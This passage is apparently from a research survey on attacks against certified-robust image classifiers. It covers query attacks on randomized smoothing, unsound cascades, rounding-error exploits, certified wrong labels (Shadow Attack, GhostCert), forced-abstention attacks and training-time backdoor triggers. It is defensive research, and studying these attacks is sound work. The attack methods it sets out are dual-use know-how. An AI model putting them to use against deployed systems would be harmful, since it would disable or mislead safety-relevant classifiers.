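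The attack, called Pointwise, uses only queries. It starts from an image that already fools the classifier and resets pixels to their original values as long as the image still fools it. Levine and Feizi ran it ten times on each of 275 digits and kept the best result. Against their classifier, the median attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence and 9 for an undefended network. The median was only 4 for a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which shows that robustness in one norm may provide little robustness in another.

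Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a successful attack, even when the correct class still had the most votes, so the finished images lie on the boundary between classes. The figure of 31 therefore does not measure wrong accepted answers. An attacker who needed a wrong label would have to change at least as many pixels, and probably more.

Part of the gap between 8 and 31 comes from the proof. At k = 45, changing 12 pixels affects more than half of the copies, so no digit can have a certificate above 11 pixels, even if every vote agrees. The rest could come from real robustness or a weak attack. Pointwise did about as well as a white-box attack on an undefended network, but Levine and Feizi ran no white-box attack on the ablation classifier, whose vote has no usable gradient.

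The CIFAR-10 evaluation included certificates but no attack. With 75 pixels kept, the classifier labelled 78.3% of pictures correctly, and the median certificate was 7 pixels. This certificate does not apply to the usual ℓ∞ attack, which changes nearly all of a picture's 1,024 pixels by a small amount.

### Direct queries against smoothing

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested randomized smoothing as a practical defence rather than as a source of certificates. They attacked 200 ImageNet images with HSJA, SurFree and RayS, three query attacks that use only the returned label, and allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries. HSJA and SurFree minimize the ℓ2 norm of the change needed to alter the label, and RayS minimizes its ℓ∞ norm, but Maho and colleagues measured all the results in ℓ2. The targets were a ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.05 or 0.15 and a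 version trained on noisy images and smoothed at σ = 0.25. All of the targets returned the class with the most votes and never abstained.

On average, the attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius. This average does not show that the classifiers are safe against all smaller changes, because the attacks may have succeeded on some images with much smaller ones. An attacker with the target's gradients could also do better than one with 2,000 labels.

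Smoothing with fewer noisy copies made the attacks less effective, but it also makes certificates smaller. Query attacks find the boundary between two classes by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. Near the boundary the vote is almost tied, so with few copies the winner changes at random from one query to the next, and the search ends in the wrong place. This affects HSJA because it estimates a gradient at a point that should lie exactly on the boundary. It affects RayS least because RayS uses the search only to shorten a change that already causes misclassification.

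This protection should not help much against a transfer attack, because a transfer attack does not search for the target's boundary. If a finished image lies well inside the wrong class, the target assigns most noisy copies to that class whether it uses 100 copies or 100,000. A target that resisted query attacks may therefore not resist transferred images equally well.

Maho and colleagues define an adversarial image by the probability that it fools the classifier, because a vote over few noisy copies can come out differently each time. Raising this probability takes only a small further change to the image. With 100 copies and σ = 0.15, an image fools the classifier 80% of the time once about 55% of all possible noisy copies are mislabeled. With two classes, an image can reach that rate as little as 0.02 beyond the point where the vote is tied. A tester can apply the same definition by submitting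 each finished image several times and reporting how often it fools the classifier.

Certified radii were also a poor guide to which targets would best resist attack. The noise-trained network had larger certified radii than the ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.15, but the two were about equally accurate and equally hard to attack. Against RayS, the noise-trained network did worse than an unsmoothed ResNet-50.

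Maho and colleagues give an example that is close to a transfer test, though it involves only one picture. They used a white-box attack to find an image on the boundary of the unsmoothed network, then kept perturbing it in the same direction. The smoothed classifier changed its label only after a further ℓ2 distance of about 4.0.

The delay comes from the shape of the boundary. If the wrong class occupies a narrow pocket near the picture, an image at the edge of the pocket fools the base network, but most of its noisy copies fall outside the pocket and are classified correctly, so the smoothed classifier still returns the correct class. If the wrong class instead curves around the picture, smoothing brings the boundary closer. An attacker who uses an unsmoothed surrogate against a smoothed target should therefore push the image well past the surrogate's boundary, if the perturbation budget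 allows.

### DUCD: a smoothed copy of the target

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, consider a defender who cannot see the target's weights. Their method, DUCD, trains a copy of the target, which they call a surrogate even though it belongs to the defender, on the target's class scores and then applies randomized smoothing to the copy. On CIFAR-10, the defender uses 20 million queries to copy a ResNet-18, and the copy labels 92.7% of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original.

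The experiments test the smoothed copy, but Li and colleagues do not state where the attack images come from. They describe a white-box attacker who knows the target's design, weights and training data and can adapt to the defence. Two of their attacks, AutoPGD and ACG, need gradients, which could come from the original target or from the copy. If the gradients came from the original target, the attack on DUCD was a transfer attack with that target as the surrogate, and if they came from the copy, it was an ordinary white-box attack.

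One result may be evidence of transfer. When the copy was trained on CIFAR-10.1, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with slightly different pictures, the success rate of ℓ∞ attacks fell below 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack relying on one dataset weakens when the two models' datasets differ. This explanation makes most sense if they made the adversarial images on the original model and tested them on the copy. But an attacker who adapts to the defence would use the copy's gradients, so the results can't count as evidence of transfer until someone checks the code.

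Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 white-box attacks, the success rate rose to 90% without the defence and stayed below 20% with it. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it was close to 100% without the defence, and DUCD lowered it by only about ten percentage points when the copy learned from the original CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing the original target directly gave similar results. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to the difficulty of certifying images against ℓ∞ attacks. The conversion between norms described earlier supports their explanation, since an ℓ2 certificate covers only very small ℓ∞ changes.

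The certified ℓ∞ figures need checking, however. Li and colleagues report that DUCD certifies 64.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.50. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.50 of every other image, so every image certified at that radius must have the same label as the grey one. The correctly certified images would then all belong to one class, which makes up about 10% of the test set. So either the radii use a different scale or the certificates are false.

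Li and colleagues also use the smoothed copy as a gate that passes only certified inputs to the original target. More than 90% of inputs passed at the noise levels they tried. They did not measure how often an adversarial image passed the gate and the target misclassified it, which is the rate that matters to an attacker.

### Why cascades of certified models are unsound

A developer may combine several certified networks to certify more pictures than any one of them can. A cascade runs the networks in a fixed order and returns the label and certificate of the first one that certifies the picture. If none does, it returns the last network's label without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every network's own certificate is sound.

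Suppose, for example, that each image is a single number and the certified radius is 1. Network A labels inputs below 5 "cat" and inputs above 5 "dog", so it can certify only inputs more than 1 away from 5. Network B labels every input "cat" and can certify all of them. The cascade runs A first.

At 5.5, A cannot certify its answer, so the cascade returns B's certified "cat". At 6.1, A certifies "dog", and the cascade returns that. The inputs are only 0.6 apart, yet the cascade gives them different labels and certifies both at a radius of 1. The cascade's certificates are false, even though A's and B's are true for their own networks, because a small change to the input can switch which network's label the cascade returns.

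A gate built on this cascade would not fix the problem, because it would accept both inputs. The earlier proof that accepted pictures with different labels are more than 2ε apart requires a sound certificate, which this cascade lacks.

CasA, the attack by Mangal and colleagues, targets each network in the cascade that disagrees with the cascade's label on the clean picture. It searches within the certified radius for an image at which that network certifies its own label and every earlier network fails to certify. CasA also attacks the last network, whose answer the cascade returns even without a certificate. A gate that accepts only certified answers would refuse an uncertified answer from the last network, but not a wrong label that an earlier network certifies.

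Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. The table gives percentages of the test set for five of the 15 cascades.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Certified by the best single network | Claimed by the cascade | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.5 | 75.6 | 43.5 |
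| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 51.7 | 58.7 | 56.7 |

The drop to 11% occurred on MNIST. CasA did much less damage on CIFAR-10, but it still showed that some certificates were false. It found adversarial images for 10% to 18% of the pictures that the cascades classified correctly and certified as robust in the ℓ∞ norm, and for 3% to 4% in the ℓ2 norm.

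Mangal and colleagues say that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the best single network's certified accuracy. Their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, none of them on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not prove that the other eight are more robust than the single network, because accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness. On one MNIST cascade, a slower version of the CasA attack that used the actual certifier instead of a faster approximation lowered accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

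CasA uses the gradients of every network in the cascade, and Mangal and colleagues did not test transfer. A transfer attacker would need a surrogate that reproduces both the cascade's labels and where each network stops certifying. An attacker who knows how the developer trained the cascade could build a similar one, but a single network trained on the cascade's outputs might not capture where the cascade switches from one network to the next.

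A vote can combine certified networks soundly. The winner is certified only if its certified votes outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. This works because a certified network cannot change its vote within the radius, so the worst case is that every uncertified network votes for the same rival. With three equally weighted networks, two certified votes for "cat" are enough whatever the third does. If each network correctly certified a different half of the test set, and the halves overlapped so that exactly two networks certified each covered image, the vote could certify 75%. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data.

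### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can make a smoothing certificate badly wrong.

The simplest example has one input value. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input and adds it back. It returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original input and class 0 otherwise. Every noisy copy of 210/255 passes this test because the computer made the copy by adding noise to 210/255. Only about 46% of noisy copies of 0 pass. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of at least 1.26 around 210/255. But the smoothed classifier gives class 0 to the input 0, which is 0.82 away.

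The proof of the smoothing radius relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby pictures. In computer arithmetic, noise can reach some values from one picture but not from the other. For a typical colour value at σ = 1, Voráček and Hein could find a shift of at most 2/255 that made at least 1% of the noisy values unreachable. If half of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values behave this way independently, the chance that a noisy copy of one picture could also have come from the other is less than about one in five million, so a base classifier can in principle tell the two pictures' noisy copies apart.

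Voráček and Hein designed a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two groups of classes. The usual procedure certifies that the classifier's correct prediction for each picture holds within an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every picture has an adversarial image within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary one to pass an audit on a known test set.

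Voráček and Hein found that rounding errors had a negligible effect on the ordinary classifiers they tested. They propose a sound version of smoothing that takes almost no extra time on images, and its certificates were very close to the usual ones. A transfer attacker therefore has little to gain from rounding errors unless the developer built the flaw in. Someone who audits a supplier's certificates should still use the sound version. Lipschitz networks are less exposed to rounding errors, because each layer adds an error of only about 10⁻⁸ and the limits on the layers keep the errors from growing much.

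Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attack models that nobody has tampered with. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest and moves the image to the edge of the computed radius. It then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers to find one that crosses the boundary. This can succeed when rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

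Attack success rates exceeded 50% on random linear classifiers and, on MNIST, reached 23% for a linear classifier and 15% for a neural network. In these tests, the calculation of the attack's length was also subject to rounding. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper limit on that length to lie within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result.

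The attack needs the model's weights and repeated access to the certifier. It would be hard to turn into a transfer attack, because some of the successful changes are smaller than the certified radius only in the 13th decimal place. A surrogate would have to match the target's decision boundary almost perfectly, and saving the image with 8 bits per colour channel would erase differences that small.

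### Wrong labels with large certificates

An attacker who can change an image by more than the certified radius can move it out of its certified region and deep into another class. The classifier then returns the wrong label with a certificate, so a system that accepts only certified predictions would accept it. The certificate is still valid, because small changes to the altered image would not change its label.

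Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack for this purpose. It makes changes that are large in the ℓ2 norm but hard to notice, such as smooth shading. For a wrong class k and a change δ, it maximises

−loss_k(x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s D(δ)

For a smoothed target, loss_k is the average loss for class k over noisy copies of the altered picture, so lowering it increases the votes for that class. C penalises large average changes to a colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. On CIFAR-10 the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the best result.

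Ghiasi and colleagues ran their attack with 400 noisy copies and 300 steps per image. It succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and a version that changes only brightness succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii of ordinary and altered images.

| Dataset | σ | Ordinary pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
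| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a large certified radius therefore doesn't indicate that the label is right. The ImageNet results are weaker at the two higher noise levels, but the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes there.

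The Shadow Attack also works against deterministic certificates. CROWN-IBP trains networks so that a certifier can bound how much an ℓ∞ change to the input affects each layer. At a certified radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack produced a certified wrong label for about 33% of images on average, while the same networks correctly certified only about 28% of unaltered images. At 2/255, the results imply a success rate of 46% to 50% for the attack, although the paper's text gives roughly 15%.

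*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) obtained similar results with smaller changes. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the regions of the picture that most influence the classifier's output. One program finds these regions, and another finds the outlines of objects so that the edges of the change follow them. GhostCert then runs PGD within those regions, using many noisy copies of the picture.

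The tests used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each target and noise level, with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 10. These budgets are ordinary for ImageNet attacks and similar in ℓ2 length to the common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced a wrong label for almost 100% of pictures, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain one chosen wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

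DensePure, which removes noise from each copy before classifying it, resisted the attack better at small budgets. GhostCert's success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the budget and noise level. In the tests with a chosen label, Vo and colleagues counted abstentions separately from wrong labels.

In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4, the classifier gave the picture the wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. That is the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify at σ = 0.5 with an error rate of 0.1%. If Vo and colleagues used those settings for this picture, the classifier put every noisy copy in that wrong class.

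A sound certificate still limits how small the change in such an attack can be. The certified balls around the original and altered pictures have different labels, so they cannot overlap, and the change must be at least as long as the sum of their radii. In this example the minimum is 1.63, and GhostCert's change was about two and a half times that. A tester can make the same comparison for any certified wrong answer whose original picture had a certified correct label. If the change is shorter than the sum of the radii, at least one certificate is false.

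The Shadow Attack and GhostCert both require white-box access, and in both studies the attackers made their images on the target model. The loss these attacks use suits a transfer attack because it pushes most noisy copies firmly into the wrong class, which leaves room for differences between surrogate and target. A tester could make such images on a public noise-trained network and submit them to a gated target. Without that experiment, the success rates above apply only to an attacker who has the target's weights.

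### Using the radius to guide the attack

A classifier that publishes a certified radius with each label gives the attacker extra information. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses the radius to find smaller adversarial changes with less computation. The attacker's first step is at least as long as the radius around the original picture, since any shorter step would leave the label unchanged. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move back toward the original by up to the radius around the altered picture and still keep the wrong label.

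Suppose the original picture has a certified radius of 0.3, and the attacker finds a wrongly labelled picture 0.9 away with a certified radius of 0.25. The attacker can move almost 0.25 back towards the original and keep the wrong label, which shortens the change to about 0.65 without further search.

Cullen and colleagues also follow the model's gradients, but a transfer attacker can use published radii without gradients. By querying each clean picture once, the attacker could find and skip those with radii larger than the budget. When a picture transfers successfully, the attacker could then use the returned radius to shrink the change, which would make the attack a hybrid.

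Hiding the certified radius would make the attack harder, but it would also keep honest users from seeing how stable a label is. An attacker with a similar certified surrogate could estimate the radii anyway. A developer who uses the radius just to accept or reject images does not need to publish it, since users only need to know whether an image passed.

### The dispute over the value of certification

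Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certified classifiers are not ready for practical use as a security measure. They object that a certificate does not show whether a picture has been altered, that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and that users may expect more from the word "guaranteed" than the mathematics provides.

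The Shadow Attack and GhostCert are good evidence for the first objection. An altered picture can have a larger radius than the original, so a system that uses the radius as a trust score will sometimes score the attacker's picture higher. The results of Maho and colleagues support the second objection, because the target with the larger certificates was not harder to attack. Cascades and rounding errors are weaker evidence against certification itself, because they are mistakes in particular methods, and researchers have proposed sound replacements for those methods.

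Several of the people who exposed the flaw in cascades also defend certification. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) accept that real attackers need not keep to a small ℓp budget. They argue that a classifier in a security-critical system must at least resist small changes, because one that doesn't is also unsafe against stronger attackers. They also argue that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone designs a better attack.

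That last argument is strongest inside the certified radius, because a sound certificate covers attacks from every surrogate, including those not yet trained, while a failed transfer attack may only reflect a poor surrogate. Outside the radius, the defender still has to respond to each new attack. Most of the changes permitted by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 fall outside the ℓ2 certificates described earlier, so the two sides are largely arguing about different attacks.

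## Attacks that force the classifier to abstain

A gated classifier that blocks every wrong answer can still be useless, because an attacker may be able to make it refuse pictures it would otherwise label correctly. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weakness affects any gate that checks whether the label stays the same everywhere within ε of the submitted picture.

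### How a small change triggers a refusal

Imagine that each picture is a single number. The classifier F labels everything below 5 "cat" and everything else "dog", and the gate abstains unless F gives the same label to every number within a radius of 1. A cat picture at 3.5 passes, because F labels everything from 2.5 to 4.5 "cat". An attacker who can change the number by up to 1 moves the picture to 4.3. F still labels it "cat", but the gate now abstains because the range from 3.3 to 5.3 includes numbers that F labels "dog".

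The refusal is unnecessary if the nearest real dog picture is at 6.5. In that case, the cat at 3.5 is the only real picture within 1 of 4.3, so "cat" must be the right answer. Leino and colleagues call such gates over-cautious because they reject inputs that F classifies consistently with every valid input within ε. The gate cannot avoid this mistake because it has only the submitted picture, not a list of the pictures that could have been the original.

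A more precise certifier does not prevent the attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues call a certifier complete if it fails only when an adversarial image exists within the radius, and incomplete if it may also fail because it cannot find a proof. The certifier in the cat example is complete, and the attack still works against it.

Leino and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on state-of-the-art certified defences. Leino's colleague Mangal concludes in his *Research Statement* that attackers can use run-time checks to "drastically reduce model utility".

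### Certification at twice the radius

If the gate's check is exact, an attacker with a budget of ε cannot force it to refuse a clean picture whose label is stable within 2ε. Let x be the clean picture, x′ the altered one and z any picture within ε of x′. By the triangle inequality,

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

F gives every point within 2ε of x the same label, including every z that the gate has to check, so the gate accepts x′.

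With an exact check, a stable label within 2ε of x is also necessary to prevent forced abstention. If some image z within 2ε of x has a different label, the attacker can submit the midpoint of x and z. The midpoint is within ε of both, so it fits the attacker's budget, and the gate finds two labels and abstains. When the gate radius r differs from the attacker's budget b, the label must be stable within r + b of x, by the same argument.

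An incomplete certifier needs a separate argument, because it may fail to prove that the label is stable around x′ even though it is. For a Lipschitz certificate, the argument uses the lead m(x) of the top score over the runner-up. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the gate accepts x when m(x) > √2 L ε. Moving the picture by at most ε lowers the lead by at most √2 L ε. If the clean picture passes the check at 2ε, then

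m(x′) ≥ m(x) − √2 L ε > 2√2 L ε − √2 L ε = √2 L ε

and the gate accepts x′. This works because one constant L applies to every picture. A certifier that calculates a new bound around each picture might get a looser bound at x′ than at x, and the gate could then refuse x′.

For example, if L = 1 and the gate radius and the attacker's budget are both 36/255, or about 0.14, the gate requires a lead of more than 0.20. A picture with a lead of 0.45 has a certified radius of 0.32, more than twice the gate radius. The attacker cannot reduce the picture's lead below 0.25, so the gate still accepts it.

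A picture with a lead of 0.30 has a certified radius of only 0.21. The gate accepts the clean version, but an attack could reduce the lead to 0.10. The lead would still be positive, so the label would still be correct, but the gate would refuse the picture.

To force that refusal, the attacker only has to reduce the lead from 0.30 to 0.20, which might take a change of 0.07, half the budget. In general, the smallest change that could force a refusal is the clean picture's certified radius minus the gate radius, which can be close to zero for a picture that barely passes. Getting a wrong answer accepted for the same picture requires a change of more than 0.28, twice the gate radius.

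These are the smallest changes that could work. Because L is a single limit for all images, a real attack may need larger changes, and some images certified at ε but not at 2ε may withstand every attack within the budget.

### What the double radius costs

Based on the certified accuracies in the LipNeXt comparison by Hu and colleagues, the largest LipNeXt with a gate at 36/255 gives a certified correct label to 81.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. It certifies 68.6% at 72/255, so an attacker with a budget of 36/255 cannot force it to abstain on any of those. The remaining 13.1% of test pictures, about one in six of those it first answers correctly, have no such guarantee.

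For the five networks in that comparison, the unprotected share ranges from 10.9% to 14.4% of the test set. Of the two LipNeXt models trained without extra images, the larger answers more images correctly when there is no attack, but the smaller has slightly higher guaranteed accuracy under attack (59.2% compared with 58.8%). The choice between them therefore depends on whether forced abstentions matter.

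Raising the gate radius to 72/255 would lower clean accuracy and leave fewer pictures safe from forced refusals. The largest LipNeXt would answer only 68.6% of clean pictures correctly, and only 55.8% have the 108/255 certificate needed to protect them from an attacker with a budget of 36/255. A developer should therefore keep the gate at ε and use 2ε to measure how many clean pictures are safe from forced refusals.

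If a classifier abstains whenever the certified ℓ2 radius is below 36/255, a clean image would need a certified radius of about 1.88 to guarantee that no perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can force an abstention. That is far larger than any of these radii.

### Forcing a smoothed classifier to refuse

The double-radius condition also applies to a gate based on randomized smoothing, apart from sampling error. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the top class's share of all possible noisy copies, falls by at most the distance the picture moves. The earlier gate, with σ and the required radius both 0.25, requires 84% of the vote. A clean picture with 95% has a radius of 0.41 and passes. Moving it by 0.25 could reduce the vote to 74% and the radius to 0.16, so the gate would refuse it even though the label would not change.

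The gate calculates the radius from a sample of noisy copies, so the number of copies matters. Suppose the developer certifies clean pictures offline with 100,000 copies but uses only 1,000 in the gate to save time. A picture with a true vote share of 98% would typically get an offline radius of about 0.51, slightly more than twice the gate radius of 0.25. After a worst-case move of 0.25, its true radius would still be about 0.26. But with 1,000 copies, the gate would typically certify a radius of only about 0.23, so it would usually refuse. A developer who relies on the double radius should leave a margin for the gate's sampling error.

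A target that runs PREDICT without checking a radius abstains only when the vote is close. With 100 copies and two classes, it typically abstains when the true share of each class is between about 33% and 67%. A picture has to move at least 0.88σ to cross that zone, or 0.22 at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 copies and the same σ, the zone can be as narrow as 0.02. Using more copies therefore makes it harder to force the target to abstain, because an attacker who cannot see the target could easily stop short of the zone or go past it into the wrong class.

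### Refusals planted during training

An attacker who can interfere with the target's training does not need a surrogate, so attacks of this kind are not transfer attacks. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), the final version of the paper by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, describes their backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden response to a trigger. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the upper left corner of the image.

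In the indirect attack, the attacker adds pictures with the trigger and random labels to the training set, in a quantity equal to 1% of the original data. The network cannot learn a consistent label for the trigger, so the scores of triggered pictures stay close together and the certifier fails. The direct attack requires control of the training process. It adds a penalty based on the certifier's lower limit for the score of the correct class y and its upper limit for each rival i:

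max( 0, min over i ≠ y of [ lower(o_y) − upper(o_i) ] )

Here o_i is the score of class i. The certificate for class y holds only if every such difference is positive, so reducing the smallest one to zero removes the certificate.

The table shows the percentage of images that the networks certified before and after the indirect attack. The traffic signs come from a German dataset with 43 classes. All radii use the ℓ∞ norm.

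| Data and radius | Training method | Clean pictures, poisoned network | Triggered pictures, unpoisoned network | Triggered pictures, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Normal | 86.6 | 88.3 | 15.6 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | Adversarial | 91.5 | 92.3 | 15.7 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | CROWN-IBP | 97.2 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | CROWN-IBP | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.6 |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | Adversarial | 56.4 | 63.1 | 17.5 |
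| Traffic signs, 0.005 | CROWN-IBP | 82.2 | 83.0 | 40.8 |

Testing on clean pictures would give the developer little warning, because in most cases the poisoned networks certify almost as many clean pictures as before. The attack failed to cause refusals in networks trained with CROWN-IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP puts so much weight on stable labels that the network gives triggered pictures arbitrary labels with large certificates. These networks labelled only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly on average, so the attacker may get wrong accepted answers instead of refusals.

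Lorenz and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the data can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of triggered inputs. In their main MNIST experiment, the indirect attack reduced the certified share to zero only at radii of 0.04 and 0.05, with normal or adversarial training. The unpoisoned networks certified at most 34% of the same pictures at those radii, so a gate would have refused most of them anyway. A version of the direct attack caused the largest drop, from about 95% to zero. The network it poisoned still labelled 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, so almost all of its refusals were unnecessary.

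Three existing backdoor defences did not solve the problem. Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection did not detect the backdoor, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to their trigger not leading to any one class. The third defence removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits. The certificates do not protect against the trigger either, because turning a black corner white changes pixels by the full range, far more than the certified radius of 0.05.

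### Would forced refusals transfer from a surrogate?

A transfer attacker has to reduce the target's lead without seeing it, and a surrogate that matches only the target's labels may be a poor guide. The target gives the same label to every image within ε of one certified at ε, so those labels don't show which direction reduces the lead fastest. Two classifiers could agree on every label within the attacker's reach and still abstain on different images.

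The surrogate therefore has to match the certificate's margin as well, so it is more important that it be built like the target and, if it is trained on the target's replies, that it keep refusals as an extra class. If the target published its certified radii, an attacker could see which clean pictures barely pass and choose those as the easiest to force into refusal. Cullen and colleagues already use such radii to find pictures that the classifier mislabels.

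The attacker can simply minimise the correct class's lead on the surrogate, as in an ordinary attack on the label, but succeeds as soon as that lead is too small on the target to pass the gate. Forced refusals probably transfer more easily than wrong accepted answers, because they can need much smaller changes and because the region between two accepted classes is at least 2r wide, so the attacker does not have to aim precisely. An image pushed all the way through the region gets a wrong accepted answer, which also counts as a success if the goal is disruption.

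The transfer studies described so far do not test this prediction on certified gates. The targets in the buffer-zone papers could abstain, but those papers did not report forced refusals separately. How often forced refusals transfer to a certified gate is therefore unknown.

A first test could train two GloRo networks with the same method but different random starting weights, make the images on one and submit them to the other. The tester should divide the pictures that the target first answers correctly into two groups:

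- **Certified radius between r and r + b.** The refusal rate in this group measures how well the attack transfers. The tester can compare it with the rate for a white-box attack and for random changes of the same length.
- **Certified radius above r + b.** This group should have no refusals. A refusal would mean that the attacker exceeded the budget or that there is a fault in the certifier.

Repeating the test with normally and adversarially trained surrogates would show whether the attacker needs to copy the certificate or can use any robust public model.

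### Fallbacks

The harm from a forced refusal depends on what happens next. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that always return an answer, perhaps a worse one, and those that protect accuracy at the cost of delay or extra resources. If the classifier abstains on a share a of pictures, the average cost per picture is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

because the model runs first in every case. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as the classifier. In the hypothetical test described earlier, an attack raised the abstention rate from 15% to 33.5%. At 10,000 pictures an hour and five seconds of human work per refusal, the work would rise from about 2.1 to 4.7 hours for every hour of operation. Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the full load, because an attacker may be able to trigger it every time.

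A change too small to notice will rarely mislead a human reviewer, but Lorenz and colleagues describe two cases where forcing the classifier to abstain can still do harm. In one, an app store sends uncertified software to manual review and may run out of reviewers. In the other, a self-driving car hands control to the driver when it cannot reliably read a traffic sign. The driver can read the sign, but the attacker has still disabled the self-driving feature.

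Using a second classifier as the fallback takes less time but can weaken the original guarantee. If a clean picture is certified just above ε, no attack within a budget of ε can change F's label for it, but an attack may force a refusal and send the picture to the second classifier. If that classifier is easy to fool, the attacker may get a wrong answer that the gated classifier alone would never have given. Returning F's own label with a warning avoids this problem for pictures that F labels correctly with a certificate before the attack, but it does not protect pictures that the gate refused from the start.

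A developer can also run a slower, more precise certifier on the refused pictures. Mangal describes a run-time check that combines approximate and exact certifiers to balance speed and precision. This can recover pictures that the fast certifier refused because it couldn't find a proof, but not pictures that really are close to another class. An attacker can still move pictures close to another class, and may also overload the slow certifier. According to Mangal, Leino and colleagues, exact methods designed for already trained networks can take five minutes per picture, even on a small ResNet. At that rate, 1,000 forced refusals would take 83 hours of computation.

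### Limits and alarms

Lorenz and colleagues suggest that guarantees on how often an attacker can force abstentions would help. Certified accuracy at r + b provides such a guarantee for small changes to ordinary pictures. With the largest LipNeXt behind a gate at 36/255, an attacker with the same budget can send at most 31.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures to the fallback, including those the gate would have rejected without an attack. A developer could use that limit to plan staff or computing time if the system's pictures resemble the test set. Training the network for a larger radius than the gate requires might lower the limit, but could also reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

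The limit does not apply to someone who can submit any picture. They might trigger refusals with random patterns or heavily altered photographs, without using a surrogate. Capping how many refusals each sender can pass to the fallback would therefore be useful whatever the certificate guarantees. Small changes matter most when the attacker needs the picture to look ordinary, or when the pictures come from honest users and the attacker can only alter them slightly.

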